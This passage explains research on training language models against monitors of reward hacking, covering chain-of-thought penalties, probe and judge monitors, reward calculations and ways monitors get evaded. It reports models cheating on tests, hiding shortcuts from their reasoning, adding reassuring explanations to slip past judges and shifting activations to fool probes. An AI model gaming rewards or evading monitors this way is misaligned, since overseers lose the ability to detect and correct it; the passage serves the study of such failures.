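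If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who tracked only mentions of hacking would have concluded that the problem was going away.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, open talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this compares only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had already found at OpenAI that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning could learn to keep cheating without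 making it obvious in that reasoning.

A company that wants to keep reasoning out of the reward can still include it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

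### Real monitors and random ones

Google's accident doesn't show whether a better monitor or a different penalty would have worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on three tasks, repeating each training run with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the data. The generator, Qwen3-4B, answered without writing out its reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes).

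Each task had a loophole. In the programming task, the model could replace the function that tested its code. In the medical task, half of the patients' questions suggested a wrong diagnosis, and agreeing with it earned half marks. In the biography task, the reward for detail was large enough that the model could score higher by inventing facts. The model learned to exploit all three without any prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it.

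The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's activations. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which read the answers and had a general description of reward hacking but was not told about the loophole. They set both to flag about 5% of honest answers in a validation set.

On the programming task, Wong and colleagues first tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer. Most runs still ended either in cheating, which they define as more cheats than correct answers, or in a collapse in the quality of the answers. The model was only slightly better at programming after training with the judge than before, and slightly worse after training with the probe.

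They then simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at improving the model's programming.

The real monitors made systematic errors, and training exploited them. The judge more often missed cheats that came with explanations or apparent justifications, and these features became more common during training. One of them appeared in 5% of cheats in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. In runs with the probe, the model first relied on cheats that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, without any gradient through the probe. The shift is worrying because it might also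 disable other tools that read activations, without any visible change in the answers.

### What a cheat is worth

The rewards in the programming task show why random errors do less damage. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. Wong and colleagues' figures fit a penalty of 3 for each flag. With a random monitor that is 90% accurate, a successful cheat earns on average

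$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

Around the time cheating tends to break out, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of these attempts, so their average reward is

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work gets more reward than cheating, and the model can't raise its reward by switching to a different kind of cheating, because the monitor is equally likely to miss every kind.

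Suppose a judge flags 5% of honest attempts and 95% of ordinary cheats, but only 30% of cheats that come with a reassuring explanation. If one cheat in twenty has such an explanation, the judge catches about 92% of all cheats, which is better than the random monitor.

| Answer | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, random monitor | 10% | 1.25 |
| Any cheat, random monitor | 90% | 0.80 |
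| Honest attempt, judge | 5% | 1.40 |
| Ordinary cheat, judge | 95% | 0.65 |
| Cheat with an explanation, judge | 30% | 2.60 |

A cheat that comes with an explanation gets nearly twice the reward of honest work. As training makes such cheats more common, the share of cheats that the judge catches falls from 92% towards 30%.

Random errors aren't enough to make a monitor safe, though. If the model solves a share p of the problems, these rewards favour honest work only when the random monitor's accuracy is above 1 − p/2, which is 82.5% for p = 0.35. With a 70% accurate monitor, a cheat earns 1.4 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.65, so the monitor shouldn't reliably prevent cheating. It still matched real monitors, which shows that their accuracy was a poor guide to how well they worked.

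*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) examines AI agents that are rewarded for completing missions and penalised for violations that a monitor detects. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. More training may then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. Baum doubts that separate alignment training would solve this, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. A reward-seeking model, which adjusts to what it believes the grader wants, would be an obvious candidate for this behaviour.

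### Easier problems and stronger penalties

The formula also suggests that easier problems should help. With a 90% accurate random monitor, cheating earns more reward than honesty on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time, even if honesty earns more on average. This matters because GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model initially solved 20% of a hard set of programming problems and 49% of an easy set. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on the easy set. Across runs with and without monitors, cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating, not just delayed it. Difficulty also mattered for Lyu and colleagues' judges,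 which were vulnerable only on hard problems.

Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Wong and colleagues found that runs with a larger average penalty early in training, relative to the rest of the reward, were less likely to end in cheating (correlation −0.65). When penalties were light or rare, the model cheated despite the occasional penalty and did not try to evade the monitor.

Larger penalties gave the model more reason to satisfy the monitor by any means. With probes, larger penalties were weakly correlated with greater shifts in the activations (magnitude 0.24). The strongest version doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up writing only wrong answers, which let it lower the probe's score.

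Developers can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, a method Wong and colleagues call screening. This gives the model less information about what the monitor responds to. With probes, screening completely prevented the shift in activations, but cheats that the probe already missed still spread. Screening did not help with judges.

A more capable judge helped. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it as training went on. The model finished with a programming score of 19.4% when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

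Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They set the monitors to flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. The table gives the change in the cheating rate compared with no monitor.

| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
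| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not lower it. On biographies, the improved judge completely suppressed invention, but the probe had little effect. The probe had caught 68% of the bad answers in its training data but only about 30% of the cheats that emerged in the run, and the easier problems and the screening made its results slightly worse.

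These are good results for monitors that originally failed, and they come from tasks other than the one that prompted the changes. But the generator was small, and the researchers knew the loopholes and could measure how often the model used them. Lowering a monitor's threshold is also easier to recommend when researchers can use a hidden check to measure how much honest work the lower threshold penalises. Wong and colleagues warn that better monitoring does not replace careful task design.

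### Does training against a monitor ruin it?

The argument that developers should never train against a monitor needs roughly five premises.

| Premise | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Real monitors make errors that depend on something the model can change | Yes |
| 2. Once flags lower the reward, training finds and reinforces those errors | Often |
| 3. The model therefore learns to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave | Sometimes |
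| 4. Other monitors then fail to reveal the remaining misbehaviour | Partly |
| 5. A monitor kept out of the reward stays informative | Partly |

The probes and judges all had the kind of errors that premise 1 describes. The only monitors without such errors were simulated using true labels, and a developer who had those labels wouldn't need a monitor.

The most revealing evidence on premise 2 comes from a probe that Wong and colleagues trained on actual cheats from three earlier programming runs. When they repeated those three runs with this probe in the reward, the model didn't start cheating and its activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still held cheating down, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. So a low cheating rate doesn't prove that a monitor is intact, because a model can learn some evasion even while the monitor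 appears to be working.

Premise 3 is too strong as a general rule, because the improved judges and the accurate lie detector led to better behaviour. Whether a model stops misbehaving or hides it may depend on how the penalty interacts with the rest of the reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify rewards on a model's reasoning by whether they agree with the reward on its output, conflict with it, or are unrelated to it. In their experiments, only conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. If a shortcut still earns full reward and the model is penalised for mentioning it, the model can keep the reward and avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This may have happened in Google's run.

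On premise 4, Wong and colleagues gave the answers from three runs to three judges not used in training. The training judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the other judges' dropped by 30% to 34%, so a second judge is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Probes may be easier to replace. Nanda expects that developers who train against a frozen probe can probably train a new one that works afterwards. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which might teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read.

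Google's comparison run supports premise 5, since open talk of hacking didn't decline when the grader had no access to the reasoning. But even when a monitor can't see the reasoning, penalising outputs alone can make the reasoning look innocent. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found two ways this happens in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs can start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each word depends on the words before it, innocent-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. They also found two ways to reduce the problem.

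A badly designed task reward can cause similar trouble even when the reward includes no monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit flawed rewards, and a separate monitor that read their reasoning mostly failed to detect this. On one task, the reward came from a judge biased towards certain models. The reasoning rarely mentioned the bias, and a stronger monitor caught no more of the hacking than a weaker one.
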